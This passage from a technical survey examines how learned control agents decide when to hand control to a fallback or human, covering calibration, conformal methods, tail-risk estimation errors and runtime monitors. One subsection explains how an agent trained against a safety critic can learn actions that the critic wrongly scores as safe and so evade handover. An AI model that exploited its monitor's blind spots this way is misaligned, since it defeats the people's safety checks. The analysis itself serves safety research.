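The budget also limits how many interventions occur, but not how long they last. ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.88 interventions per successful training episode, but the human performed 43.6 of the 103.6 actions. LazyDAgger, an earlier method, averaged 1.46 interventions but 13.2 human actions. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the human by adding the switching time to the length of an intervention, then multiplying by the number of interventions. By that measure, ThriftyDAgger was less of a burden than LazyDAgger only if each switch took the human longer than about 52 robot steps.

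The main simulated task was to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Every method started with 30 human demonstrations. The table shows how often the trained robots succeeded with and without human help.

| Method | What triggers a handover | Success alone | Success with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | No handovers | 24 of 100 | Not tested |
| SafeDAgger | Predicted difference from the human's action | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
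| LazyDAgger | As above, with a stricter test for returning control | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| HG-DAgger | A human who watches the robot all the time | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | Risk | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | Novelty | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

Both triggers helped the robot learn. With a human available to take over after training, removing the risk trigger reduced successes by only two out of 20, while removing the novelty trigger reduced them by eight.

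In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with LazyDAgger. With ThriftyDAgger, participants also found more matching pairs of cards (33.0 versus 20.9) and intervened less often (7.9 times versus 10.0). With HG-DAgger, participants watched the robots continuously instead of playing, but the robots completed only 5.1 tasks.

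The methods were then tested on a physical surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs. Without help, the robot succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts when trained with ThriftyDAgger and 10 of 15 when trained with HG-DAgger. With help, it succeeded every time under both methods. All of these tests used a target of 1%, so they show that this target worked but not how to choose one.

### Calibrating on states where the agent did badly

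A budget fixes how often the system hands over control, regardless of the danger. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, instead fixes the share of bad states the system may miss. The agent controls a local electricity network by adjusting generators, batteries and voltage equipment. The fallback is an optimiser that looks for the cheapest settings that keep the network within its limits during the current period.

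The calibration uses data that the agent did not train on. For each state, Zhang compares the agent's long-run reward and constraint cost with those of a reference policy. A state is critical if the agent does worse than the reference by more than a set tolerance on either measure. The threshold is a low quantile of the trigger scores in the critical states. With 200 critical states and a permitted miss rate of 10%, about 20 score below the threshold and are missed, and the rest trigger a handover.

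This method controls missed handovers on the calibration set, but not false ones, because it never uses the scores of states where the agent did well. If 700 of 1,000 good states scored above the threshold instead of none, the threshold and the miss rate would stay the same, but the system would hand over needlessly in 70% of good states instead of 0%.

The designer could instead take a high quantile of the scores in good states, which would set the false-handover rate but not the miss rate. One threshold can keep both rates low only if the scores separate good states from bad ones well. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, search for a threshold that minimises needless interventions, but their trigger is the distance between the agent's action and a verified policy's action, not a risk estimate.

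Zhang's system uses epistemic uncertainty as its trigger. It runs several distributional critics multiple times each, with random parts of the network switched off, to get a set of estimated return distributions for the same action. The uncertainty score is the average squared difference between the quantiles of these distributions and those of the average distribution.

If one of two estimates predicts a return of −10 for certain and the other predicts −20 for certain, the epistemic score is 25 and the aleatoric score, the average variance within each estimate, is 0. If each estimate instead gives −10 and −20 equal probability, the epistemic score is 0 and the aleatoric score is 25.

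Zhang chose the epistemic score because the two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. Zhang uses the aleatoric score only to describe the normal risk from changes in sunshine, prices and demand. A high epistemic score suggests conditions that training did not cover, such as a heatwave, storm damage or an attack on the sensors. In those conditions, a neural network can confidently propose an unsafe action, and its estimate of the tail would also be unreliable.

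The drawback is that the trigger does not respond to known risks. If the critics all estimate a 5% chance that an action will overload a line, the epistemic score is close to zero and the agent keeps control, even though the fallback might have avoided the overload. The system relies on constrained training to make such actions rare.

Zhang tested the rule on a simulated low-voltage network with 907 connection points. With a permitted miss rate of 10%, the fallback took over in 75.8% of held-out episodes. It removed 94.0% of the agent's excess constraint cost in critical states and 90.7% of its shortfall in reward. The handover rate is high, and the results do not show how many handovers were necessary.

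Simpler methods, which measure how far a state is from the training data, recognised unfamiliar conditions almost as well as the epistemic score did, with AUCs of 0.967 to 0.977 compared with 0.971 to 0.986. The epistemic score was much better at identifying which unfamiliar conditions did harm. Its rank correlation was 0.61 with lost reward and 0.46 with extra constraint cost, while the simpler methods' correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.11.

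### What conformal calibration guarantees

Zhang's 10% miss rate describes the calibration states, and the rate in new states may be higher. Conformal calibration adjusts the quantile to give a guarantee for a new state. Suppose a designer has scores for n critical states and a new critical state comes up. If the n + 1 states are exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution does not depend on their order, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. The probability that it lies below the kth lowest calibration score is then at most k/(n + 1).

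To keep the miss rate at or below m, the designer sets the threshold at the kth lowest score among n critical states, where k is m(n + 1) rounded down. With 200 critical states and m = 10%, k is 20 and the miss probability is at most 20/201, or just under 10%. With eight critical states, k is 0, so the system has to hand over every time to guarantee the same rate.

The guarantee holds however inaccurate the critic is. Even if its scores were random, a threshold at their 10% quantile would catch 90% of critical states, because it would trigger a handover in 90% of all states. Conformal calibration therefore controls the miss rate, but keeping false handovers down requires an informative score.

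The miss rate is an average over all critical states. If a fifth of them occur in rain, a system could miss half of those and none of the others and still have a miss rate of 10%. The probability is also an average over random choices of the calibration set, so a particular set can give a threshold with a somewhat higher miss rate.

Exchangeability is hard to achieve in control problems. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) points out that the states and actions along a trajectory are not exchangeable, because each state depends on the one before. A thousand critical states from ten episodes contain much less information than a thousand from separate episodes. The threshold also affects which states the system visits, since a handover changes the trajectory. If deployment brings conditions missing from the calibration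 data, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Adjusting the threshold during operation

Huriot and colleagues avoid the assumption by changing the threshold as errors come in. Their method, Adaptive Conformal Filtering, uses adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021 for data that arrive in sequence.

The method starts with a critic that estimates a safety value for each action, which is roughly the smallest distance to an obstacle over the rest of the run if the agent takes that action and the fallback acts from then on. The system hands control to the fallback when this value is too low. The fallback is the safest policy the system has learned, but it has no safety guarantee.

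A fixed rule hands over when the value Q of the agent's proposed action is below a small margin ε. The adaptive rule adds an allowance for errors in the critic:

hand over if Q < q_t + γε + (1 − γ)l_t

where l_t is the current distance to the nearest obstacle, γ is the discount factor and q_t is the allowance. After each step, the system uses its next observation to calculate an updated target for the value it has just predicted. It records how much the prediction exceeded the target, or zero if it did not. The allowance is a high quantile of these recorded overestimates.

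Suppose γ = 0.98, ε = 0.1 and the nearest obstacle is 2 units away. If the allowance is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.098 + 0.04 = 0.638, and an action with a value of 0.4 triggers a handover. If the critic has been more accurate and the allowance is only 0.05, the threshold is 0.188 and the same action does not trigger a handover.

The system also adjusts which quantile it uses. Let r be the error rate that the designer accepts (Huriot and colleagues write it as α) and r_t the rate that the system uses at step t. The allowance q_t is the quantile at level 1 − r_t, and the update is

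r_{t+1} = r_t + λ(r − e_t)

where e_t is 1 if the latest overestimate exceeded the allowance and 0 if it did not. With r = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each error lowers r_t by 0.04 and each step without an error raises it by 0.01. The changes cancel out when one step in five has an error, which is the accepted rate. If r_t gets close enough to zero, the allowance becomes infinite and the fallback takes over regardless of the score.

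This holds the long-run error rate at r without assuming exchangeability. After T steps, the difference between the observed rate and r is at most

(max{r_1, 1 − r_1} + λ) / (Tλ).

If r_t starts at 0.2, this equals 17/T, so the error rate is at most 21.7% over 1,000 steps but could be as high as 37% over the first 100. The system starts with no allowance because no errors have been recorded, and it becomes cautious only after the critic has made mistakes.

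The proof bounds the share of errors across all steps, including those where the fallback acts. It does not establish Huriot and colleagues' further claim that at least 1 − r of the agent's own steps will keep the safety value above ε in the long run. Suppose the agent controls 200 of 1,000 steps and the fallback controls the rest. With r = 0.2, the bound permits about 200 errors, and all of them could occur on the agent's steps.

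The guarantee also concerns the learned safety value, not real accidents. The system detects an error when the critic's later estimate is lower than its earlier one implied. If the critic fails to recognise a glass door in either image, the two estimates agree and the system records no error before the collision. Huriot and colleagues describe the guarantee as soft and assume that changes in the learned value go together with changes in real safety.

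In the first experiment, a simple simulated car had to steer past two obstacles using overhead images. Some tests included random changes in speed or steering that were absent from training. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps each. Unsafe steps are those where the learned value fell below the margin of 0.1.

| Test conditions | Fixed: unsafe steps | Fixed: fallback steps | Adaptive: unsafe steps | Adaptive: fallback steps |
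|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 1.2 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 22.3 |
| Random speed | 3.8 | 13.9 | 2.0 | 22.2 |
| Random steering | 4.8 | 18.4 | 1.7 | 25.7 |
| Random speed and steering | 3.4 | 18.2 | 2.4 | 25.7 |

The adaptive rule had fewer unsafe steps in every test, but it used the fallback for 40% to 119% more steps. A higher fixed threshold would also have increased fallback use, so this experiment doesn't show that adapting the threshold caused the reduction in unsafe steps.

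The second experiment gives better evidence. A simulated car, again using images, had to reach a series of goals among fixed hazards and movable cubes. Steps counted as unsafe here if their learned value was below zero. Over 25 runs of 1,000 steps, the fixed rule averaged 140.1 unsafe steps and used the fallback for 435.0 steps. With r = 0.2, the adaptive rule averaged 36.0 unsafe steps and used the fallback for 424.4, so it handed over at better moments, at least as measured by the critic.

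The agent reached 5.92 goals per run on its own, but only 1.16 with the fixed rule and 1.20 with the adaptive one. Both experiments measure safety with the same learned value that triggers the handovers, and neither comparison counts collisions. A danger that the critic can't detect would therefore neither trigger a handover nor show up in the results.

### Learning a CVaR threshold

Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adjust a threshold, δ, on CVaR itself. Their system uses a model of the robot to change each proposed action so that the CVaR of future cost stays below δ. The study tests a way of setting the threshold, but the system doesn't hand control to a human or fallback.

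The designer chooses a budget for the discounted cost of an episode. After each episode, for the states visited, the system compares how far the actual cost exceeded the budget with how far the estimated CVaR exceeded the threshold δ, then moves δ to bring the two closer together. Suppose the budget is 1, the estimated CVaR was 8 and the actual cost was 5. The cost was 4 over budget, so δ moves towards 4, where the CVaR would be 4 over the threshold. If the actual cost had been only 0.5, δ would have moved towards 8.5, where the same CVaR would be acceptable.

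In a simulated air-hockey task, low fixed thresholds restricted the robot so much that it learned slowly. The robot also saw too little of the table, which slowed the learning of the safety estimate. High fixed thresholds led to more violations. The learned threshold started high and fell during training, which gave a better balance between learning speed and violations.

When the threshold δ is learned, the designer's choice of tail mass α has less effect, because a smaller α raises the estimated CVaR but δ can rise to compensate. Günster and colleagues found that α mainly affected how cautiously the robot explored early in training, before δ had settled. For two of their three tasks, they selected settings that averaged the worst 90% of outcomes. Under the normal distribution they assume, that average is only 0.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the results provide little evidence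 about rare, severe costs.

The method also needs a budget that the agent can meet. In a task where a cart had to carry an upright pole to a target, budgets of 0.1 and 5 were too low. The threshold fell towards zero, and the agent balanced the pole at the starting position instead of moving towards the target. A handover rule with a threshold learned this way could leave the fallback in control almost all the time.

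## How errors in the estimated tail make the rule misfire

If the critic underestimates the tail risk, the system misses handovers, and if it overestimates the risk, the system hands over needlessly. The estimate can be wrong even if the critic has learned perfectly, because the system has to compute the CVaR from a limited number of quantiles.

### Too few quantiles

Action A has a true CVaR of 24 at α = 5%, so a rule with a threshold of 20 should hand over. Suppose a perfectly trained critic has 32 outputs, each at the midpoint of an equal 3.125% share of the distribution. The highest output is at the 98.4% level, where A's cost is 10, and the next is at 95.3%, where the cost is 0. The critic's worst 5% therefore consists of 3.125% at a cost of 10 and 1.875% at a cost of 0, which gives an estimate of 6.25. This estimate leaves out the possible cost of 100 and falls below the threshold,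 so the agent keeps control.

| Evenly spaced outputs | Estimated CVaR of A | Decision with a threshold of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.0 | agent acts |
| 32 | 6.25 | agent acts |
| 51 | 43.1 | hand over |
| 64 | 34.4 | hand over |
| 100 | 24.0 | hand over |

More outputs do not always bring the estimate closer to the truth. If the worst outcome has probability p, it affects the outputs only when there are more than 1/(2p) of them, which is 50 for a 1% outcome and 500 for a 0.1% outcome. Just above that number, the single output that represents the outcome gives it almost twice its real probability. With a threshold of 30, the critics with 51 and 64 outputs would therefore cause false handovers on A.

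It is better to space the same 32 outputs evenly within the worst 5%. Six of them then fall on the cost of 100 and 13 on the cost of 10, so the estimate is 22.8 and the rule hands over control. An implicit quantile network can do this without changing its architecture, but its outputs at those levels are reliable only if training has covered them well.

### Random quantile levels

Many systems draw the levels at random for each estimate. If all 32 draws come from the worst 5%, each has a 20% chance of landing on the cost of 100 and a 40% chance of landing on the cost of 10. The estimate is correct on average, at 24, but its standard deviation is 6.8, and it falls below 20 in about 28% of queries.

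The noise also causes false handovers. If A's worst cost were 60 instead of 100, its true CVaR would be 16, but the estimate would exceed 20 in about 15% of queries. With 512 draws, the standard deviation for the original action falls to 1.7, and the rule misses the handover in fewer than 1% of queries.

Drawing from the whole range is much less efficient. Of 32 such draws, only 1.6 on average land in the worst 5%, and 19% of the time none do. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) addresses this problem for an agent that trades to offset financial risk. The system draws a level τ with probability density proportional to e^(−τ/T), which favours low returns, and weights each draw by the inverse of that density so that the extra draws from the low end don't distort the estimate. A controller adjusts T to keep the share of draws in the tail near a target.

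At T = 0.1, 39% of draws would fall in the worst 5%. Zhang's example target is much lower, at 1.5 times α, which here is 7.5% of draws, or 2.4 out of 32. The system can also increase the number of tail draws directly.

Zhang bounds the estimation error by a sum of two terms. The first shrinks as more draws land in the tail, but the second grows with the gap between α and the share of draws that land there. The second term is probably too pessimistic about oversampling the tail, since the weights already correct for it.

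The experimental support is limited. Removing the controller worsened tail losses and made training less stable, but the comparison gives only the direction of each change, and all the markets were simulated. The system also adjusts unsafe trades instead of handing over control. A handover rule can remove the noise at decision time more simply by using evenly spaced levels within the tail. Weighted sampling is more useful during training, when the critic also has to learn the rest of the distribution.

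### Too few outcomes

So far the critic has been perfect, but a real one learns from a limited number of outcomes. The error this causes follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. Near its minimum, a small mistake in VaR hardly changes the result, so most of the uncertainty comes from the average excess above VaR. With n independent outcomes,

standard error of CVaR ≈ SD[(C − VaR)₊] / (α√n)

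where SD is the standard deviation. For A at α = 5%, this is about 201/√n, or 6.3 with 1,000 outcomes and 2.0 with 10,000. About 27% of datasets with 1,000 outcomes would put A's CVaR below the threshold of 20.

That is almost the same miss rate as with 32 random levels, but averaging several queries helps only with random levels, because they give a new error at every query. An error from the dataset stays the same until the critic gets new data, so the system repeats the mistake every time the agent proposes that action.

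Lower values of α leave fewer outcomes in the tail to estimate from. Of 1,000 outcomes, 50 are in the worst 5%, ten in the worst 1% and one in the worst 0.1%. If costs vary about as much within each of these tails, the standard error grows as 1/√α, so an estimate at 1% needs five times as many outcomes as one at 5% to be equally precise.

The sample estimate is also too low on average. The formula chooses the value of b that gives the lowest result for the sample, so it partly fits the sample's chance variations. At α = 1%, A's true CVaR is 100, but the worst ten of 1,000 outcomes average about 89. When a sample has fewer than ten disasters, milder costs make up the rest of the worst ten and lower the average, but extra disasters can't raise it above 100. Small samples therefore tend to cause missed handovers.

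Keswani and colleagues bound the error in the critic's CVaR by δ/√α, where δ is the root mean square error of its quantiles over all levels. Suppose a critic gets every quantile of A right except in the worst 1%, where it outputs 10 instead of 100. Then δ is 9. At α = 5%, the bound is about 40 and the actual error is 18, but at α = 1%, both are 90.

In principle, a designer could subtract δ/√α from the threshold as a safety margin. With δ = 1 and α = 5%, a threshold of 20 would become 15.5. But calculating δ requires the true quantiles, so in practice its value is an assumption about the critic.

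The CVaR error caused by wrong probabilities can grow even faster as α shrinks. In *Learning Controlled Stochastic Differential Equations*, Brogat-Motte, Bonalli and Rudi (2024) learn models of randomly moving systems from recorded runs and bound the resulting CVaR error. If the size of the cost never exceeds M, the bound is 2M/α times the total absolute difference between the true and estimated probability densities. With M = 100 and a total difference of 0.002, the bound is 8 at α = 5% and 40 at α = 1%.

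The bound divides by α because a modelling error of the same size takes up a larger share of the tail as α shrinks. Suppose a model leaves out a failure that costs 100 and has a probability of 0.1%. That failure adds 2 to the true CVaR at α = 5%, 10 at α = 1% and 100 at α = 0.1%.

### Extrapolating beyond the recorded costs

Extreme-value methods try to estimate the far tail from less extreme outcomes. A classical result, which Balkema and de Haan published in 1974 and Pickands in 1975, says that for many continuous distributions the excess above a high level u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

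P(C − u > y, given C > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. The designer fits both to the outcomes above u. If p_u is the share of outcomes above u, and ξ is below 1 and not 0, then

VaR_α = u + (σ/ξ)[(α/p_u)^(−ξ) − 1]

CVaR_α = (VaR_α + σ − ξu) / (1 − ξ).

Suppose 50 of 1,000 outcomes cost more than 20, and the best fit is σ = 10 and ξ = 0.2. At α = 0.1%, the VaR is 79 and the CVaR is 107. The fit seems very useful here because the data contain only one outcome that far into the tail.

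Fifty outcomes give an imprecise estimate of ξ, with a standard error of about 0.17. Lowering ξ by that amount and refitting σ to the same data gives a CVaR of about 81, while raising it gives about 153. A threshold of 100 lies between these values, so 50 outcomes are too few to determine whether to hand over.

The method also assumes that the worst outcomes continue the pattern of the moderately bad ones. That's plausible for the overload on a power line, which can rise smoothly. The assumption fails for action A, because its costs of 10 give no indication that a cost of 100 is possible. Similarly, a car's near misses are useful for predicting slightly worse driving errors but not much help in predicting a brake failure. If the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, there are no excesses to fit.

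Extrapolation is therefore most useful for testing how much the handover decision depends on ξ. None of the handover systems discussed so far uses extrapolation, so their results don't show whether it would prevent missed handovers.

### Biases that more data may not remove

A distributional critic usually learns from its own outputs for the next state, and this can remove a rare disaster from its estimates for states several steps earlier. Suppose an action takes a robot onto a ramp 10% of the time, and a robot on the ramp has a 10% chance of a crash with a loss of 100. The action's crash probability is 1%, so its CVaR at α = 5% is 20.

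With 32 evenly spaced outputs, the critic correctly estimates a CVaR of 100 on the ramp, where three of its outputs are 100. But when it learns about the earlier action, only 10% of its targets come from the ramp, and 3/32 of those are 100. That makes 0.94% of all targets, less than the 1.56% needed to affect the highest output, so all 32 outputs for that action are zero. A rule with a threshold of 15 therefore doesn't hand over until the robot is on the ramp, when the fallback may have too little time to act.

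Neural networks also smooth over differences between similar states. Suppose the critic can't distinguish black ice from a wet road, and one slippery-looking patch in 50 is ice. The crash probability is 50% on ice and 0.1% on a wet road, so the critic learns the average, 1.1%, for both. With a threshold of 2%, the learner never hands over control on ice, and with a threshold of 1%, it also hands over on every wet road. More examples of the same kind don't help, because the estimate stays near 1.1%. The critic needs an input that separates the two cases, such as road temperature.

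The loss function can also bias the estimate. Keswani and colleagues, like Hoel and colleagues, use a squared error below a cut-off κ and an absolute error above it. If the designer scales costs to lie between 0 and 1 and sets κ to 1, every error is squared, and the outputs become expectiles instead of quantiles. Expectiles also depend on the size of the costs beyond them. For A, the two highest of 32 outputs become 39 and 17 on the original scale, and the estimated CVaR rises from 6.25 to 30.8. The designer can avoid this bias by making κ small relative to the costs that matter.

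The network estimates each level separately, so it can also give a higher level a smaller cost than a lower level. Suppose a 100-output critic should give 0, 0, 10, 10 and 100 for A's worst 5%, but it swaps the 100 with the 0 just below the tail. The top five levels then average 4 instead of 24. Sorting all the outputs first, as Killian and colleagues do with their samples, restores the 24. Sorting never causes a missed handover because it never lowers the estimated tail cost, but it doesn't correct wrong values.

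Finally, the agent may propose an action that the data don't cover. The network still produces an estimate, which could be far too high or too low. Brogat-Motte and colleagues state this limit for their own method. Their basic guarantee bounds the average error over the control inputs in the training distribution, so errors on rare inputs have little effect on it, and it doesn't cover inputs outside that distribution. The bound also stays above zero unless the number of different inputs grows, however densely the method samples times and states.

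### Ensembles and deliberate pessimism

An ensemble can show when a critic's estimate is unreliable. Suppose five networks estimate an action's CVaR at 12, 14, 15, 18 and 26. The mean is 17, which is below a threshold of 20, but the highest estimate is 26. A rule that uses the highest estimate, or the mean plus one standard deviation (21.9), hands over control.

*DRL-ORA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) treats the estimates from several networks as equally likely values and applies a risk measure such as CVaR to them. To control how much risk an agent takes when exploring, the algorithm adjusts the tail mass to keep the measured risk as stable as possible over time. Stability is a poor guide for a handover rule because the measured risk is also stable when every network's estimate leaves out the same danger.

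This can happen easily if the networks learn from the same records. If 100 recorded outcomes of action A include no disaster (a cost of 100), resampling the records for each network can't add one, so all the networks' estimates show A as fairly safe and there is no disagreement to serve as a warning. If the records contain one disaster, each resampled dataset has a 37% chance of leaving it out, so the networks' estimates differ, which is a useful warning.

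Networks with different starting values tend to disagree about inputs far from their training data, so an ensemble of them is better at detecting unfamiliar states than at detecting unseen outcomes in familiar states. An ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its networks share, such as confusing ice with a wet road.

Making the networks more diverse can also make the tail estimate less accurate. Keswani and colleagues add noise when training their reward critics to keep them from becoming too similar. When they did the same with the cost critic, its quantiles became unstable, its CVaR estimates became inaccurate and the agent violated its cost limit. They therefore train a single cost critic without the added noise.

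Taking the highest estimate also makes the rule more cautious than intended. If five networks have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5, the highest estimate is 5.8 too high on average. An action with a true CVaR of 15 would then score about 21 and trigger a false handover at a threshold of 20.

The effect can be much larger if training uses the higher estimate in its targets, as Recovery RL does with two networks. Suppose this raises each target by 0.1 on average. Each round of training builds on the raised values from the last, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the total increase can reach 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. A designer has to calibrate the threshold on the resulting scores, not on the CVaR they are supposed to represent.

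A penalty on unfamiliar actions, which accounted for most of the gain in the sepsis study, applies caution more precisely. It doesn't help when a familiar action has a rare, disastrous outcome that is missing from the data. It also raises the estimated risk of new actions that are safe, so an agent that improves its policy may trigger more false handovers.

Pessimism can even cause missed handovers when the rule compares the agent with the fallback, as SAILR does. Suppose the agent's true risk is 25% and the fallback's is 2%, so a rule with a margin of 5 percentage points should hand over. If the fallback has rarely acted in such states, a pessimistic critic's estimate of the fallback's risk might be 22%. The estimated difference is then 3 points, and the agent keeps control. The designer therefore needs data on the fallback's actions as well as the agent's.

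### Agents that learn to pass the test

The errors described so far don't depend on the agent's objective. An agent that trains against the critic can make them worse, because it earns more reward by finding actions whose tail risk the critic underestimates.

Suppose the agent can choose among 20 actions, each with a true CVaR of 25, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5. With a threshold of 20, each action has a 16% chance of passing by mistake, but the chance that at least one passes is 97%. An agent that searches for an action that passes will therefore almost always keep control, even though every action should trigger a handover.

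Training can lead the agent to exploit the critic's errors even without an explicit search step. SAILR's penalty for handovers depends on the critic's score, so the agent can avoid the penalty equally well by choosing a safe action or a dangerous one that the critic wrongly scores as safe.

A second critic that the agent doesn't train against can catch some of these actions. If its errors were independent of the first critic's, an action the agent selects would pass the second test 16% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 and the agent chooses the action with the lowest score, the action passes about 75% of the time. A second critic that shares data and architecture with the first may therefore add little protection.

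The designer can also keep retraining the critic on the agent's latest actions. This corrects errors only after the agent has tried the actions, so the early attempts should happen in a simulator. Even then, a recent batch is unlikely to contain a disaster that happens once in 10,000 episodes.

### Rapid switching

Noise matters most when the risk is near the threshold. Suppose the true CVaR stays at 19, the threshold is 20 and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3. The estimate exceeds the threshold 37% of the time. If the system checks ten times a second, handing control to the fallback when the latest estimate exceeds the threshold and to the learner otherwise, control changes hands 4.7 times a second on average.

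Separate thresholds for handing over and returning control reduce the switching. The table assumes that the true CVaR stays at 19 whoever is in control.

| Rule | Changes of control per second | Time under the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over above 20, return at or below 20 | 4.7 | 37% |
| Hand over above 20, return below 15 | 1.5 | 80% |
| Hand over above 25, return below 15 | 0.4 | 20% |

Lowering only the return threshold keeps the rule as sensitive as before, but the fallback is then in control most of the time even though the true risk is acceptable. Raising the handover threshold as well fixes that but delays necessary handovers. If the true CVaR rose to 22, the third rule would take an average of 0.6 seconds to respond, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the other two.

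Averaging recent estimates has a similar drawback. Averaging nine independent estimates cuts the standard deviation from 3 to 1, but the average takes almost a second to fully reflect a sudden change. Neither two thresholds nor a longer average corrects a persistent error. If the critic underestimates the risk by 10 at every step, both methods make the wrong decision more stable.

### Monitors that accumulate evidence

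Small surprises can together reveal a persistent error that no single estimate shows. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to check a learned safety function while the system runs. The function, called a barrier certificate, gives each state a nonnegative value B, which is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If B never rises on average from one step to the next, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most B's starting value.

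A learned certificate may break that last condition, especially if the environment has changed. B can rise by chance at any single step, so the monitor looks for a sustained rise. It starts with an evidence score M of 1 and updates it after each step:

new M = M × [1 + λ(new B − old B)]

The stake λ depends only on earlier changes in B. It is zero when recent changes add up to a fall, grows when B has been rising steadily, and never exceeds 1/B, so M can't become negative.

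If the certificate is valid, M can't grow on average, whatever the stakes. The probability that M ever reaches 1/f is then at most f, by a result Jean Ville published in 1939. For a false-alarm limit of 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 20. The limit covers the whole run, so the system can check at every step. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate would raise at least one false alarm 99% of the time over 100 independent checks.

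The drawback is that the alarm comes late. Suppose B starts at 0.02 and rises by 10% at each step. With the largest permitted stake, M also grows by 10% per step and reaches 20 after 32 steps, when B is already 0.42. In general, if B rises without interruption, M can't grow by a larger factor than B, so B has to increase at least twentyfold before a monitor with a 5% limit raises an alarm.

Cao and colleagues tested a monitor on a simulated oscillator with a learned controller and an invalid certificate. The evidence took about 300 steps to reach the alarm level, and the monitor raised no alarms when run for only 100 steps. Over 400 steps, stopping the system at the alarm reduced the share of runs that left the safe region from 42.9% to 22.7%.

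The monitor was also tested on a simulated robot arm controlled by a pre-trained model that turns images and instructions into movements. The arm performed three tasks with six kinds of fault, such as a rotated movement command or a constant force on the hand. A run was unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. When the monitor raised an alarm, a protective stop set the movement command to zero and locked the joints, so the test actually transferred control to a simple fallback.

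The designer can vary the alarm level during a run. The early-alarm setting started at 37% of its final level, and the late-alarm setting at 55 times its final level. The table covers 180 runs with faults for each setting. Without the stop, 46.1% of these runs were unsafe.

| Alarm level | Limit on false alarms per run | Runs with an alarm, without the stop | Unsafe runs with the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
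| Low at first | 27% | 76.1% | 10.6% |
| Constant | 10% | 72.8% | 22.2% |
| High at first | 10% | 35.0% | 36.1% |

The setting with the weakest guarantee gave the best protection. The paper's formula gives the 27% limit on false alarms, but none of the 30 runs without a fault raised an alarm under any setting. Thirty runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent.

Even the early-alarm setting was too slow for some faults, with which the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, or just under 2 seconds, before enough evidence had built up. When an alarm came before the arm would have left, the median warning was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds. That is plenty for a protective stop, but slightly less than the 2.72 seconds drivers need on average to take over.

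The guarantee also limits alarms only while the certificate is valid, so it allows false handovers when the certificate is invalid but the system is not in danger. In one simulated system, a new disturbance made the certificate invalid and 47.3% of runs raised an alarm, although no run left the safe region. On the robot, none of the 30 runs with a weak push on the hand were unsafe, but the early-alarm setting raised an alarm in half of them. Stopping at the alarm reduced the number of completed tasks in those runs from 12 to 10.

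A similar monitor could check the risk scores in a handover rule. If a critic's undiscounted violation probability is accurate, it stays the same on average from one step to the next. An accurate CVaR of the whole episode's cost, including costs already incurred, never rises on average. In the sticking-valve example, the CVaR starts at 20 and then becomes 100 in 10% of episodes and 0 in the rest, so its average falls to 10. A sustained rise in either score would therefore be evidence that the critic had underestimated the risk.

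Cao and colleagues tested only barrier certificates, so the delay for a CVaR monitor is unknown. It would probably be longer than for barrier certificates, because an accurate CVaR often falls on average, and the monitor could detect an underestimate only if it outweighed that fall. The monitor would also have to run alongside the ordinary threshold, which can respond to a sudden danger at once. Adaptive Conformal Filtering responds to the critic's errors by moving the threshold instead of raising an alarm.

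### Outcomes that a handover hides

When the critic overestimates a risk and control passes to the fallback, nobody sees what the agent's action would have led to, so the error can persist. An underestimate lets the agent act, and the outcome eventually exposes the error, perhaps through an accident.

Suppose 1,000 different situations each have a true CVaR of 15, and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 5. With a threshold of 20, about 160 of them trigger a false handover. The system keeps collecting outcomes in the other 840 but gets no direct evidence about these 160. The critic may still learn something from similar situations, but otherwise the false handovers continue.

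The opposite error is to credit the agent with outcomes the fallback achieved. Recovery RL avoids this by training its critic on the executed action.

Early intervention can reduce what a system learns, as it did in the robot-arm study. Cao and colleagues used the recorded runs to estimate how each fault changed the arm's movements, then corrected the commands. Each recording ended when the alarm went off or the arm left the workspace. On one task with two of the faults, the recordings had 94 and 85 steps under the early-alarm setting, and only one of 20 corrected runs succeeded. Under the constant level, they had 141 and 115 steps, and 16 of 20 corrected runs succeeded.

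One remedy is to let the agent act in a small, randomly chosen share of the cases where the rule would hand over. If that share is 2%, each observed outcome stands for 50 cases, so the designer can estimate what would have happened had the agent acted in all of them. But 500 handover cases would yield only about ten outcomes, far too few to estimate a tail, and some of them could be accidents. That risk is reasonable for a slow robot in a padded test area, but not for a patient with sepsis.

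A simulator can run the agent's proposed action from the moment of the handover without putting anyone at risk. This gives the critic useful feedback on false handovers if the simulator reproduces rare failures accurately. If the simulator and the critic learned from the same records, a failure missing from those records will also be missing from the simulation.

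## How the handover rate trades against autonomy

A stricter threshold makes the system hand over more often. This usually reduces harm, but the agent does less of the work, and either the task takes longer or a person spends more time helping. To see the trade-off, a designer can run the same agent with many thresholds and plot harm on one axis and lost autonomy on the other. Each threshold gives one point on a curve that runs from the agent always acting to the fallback always acting.

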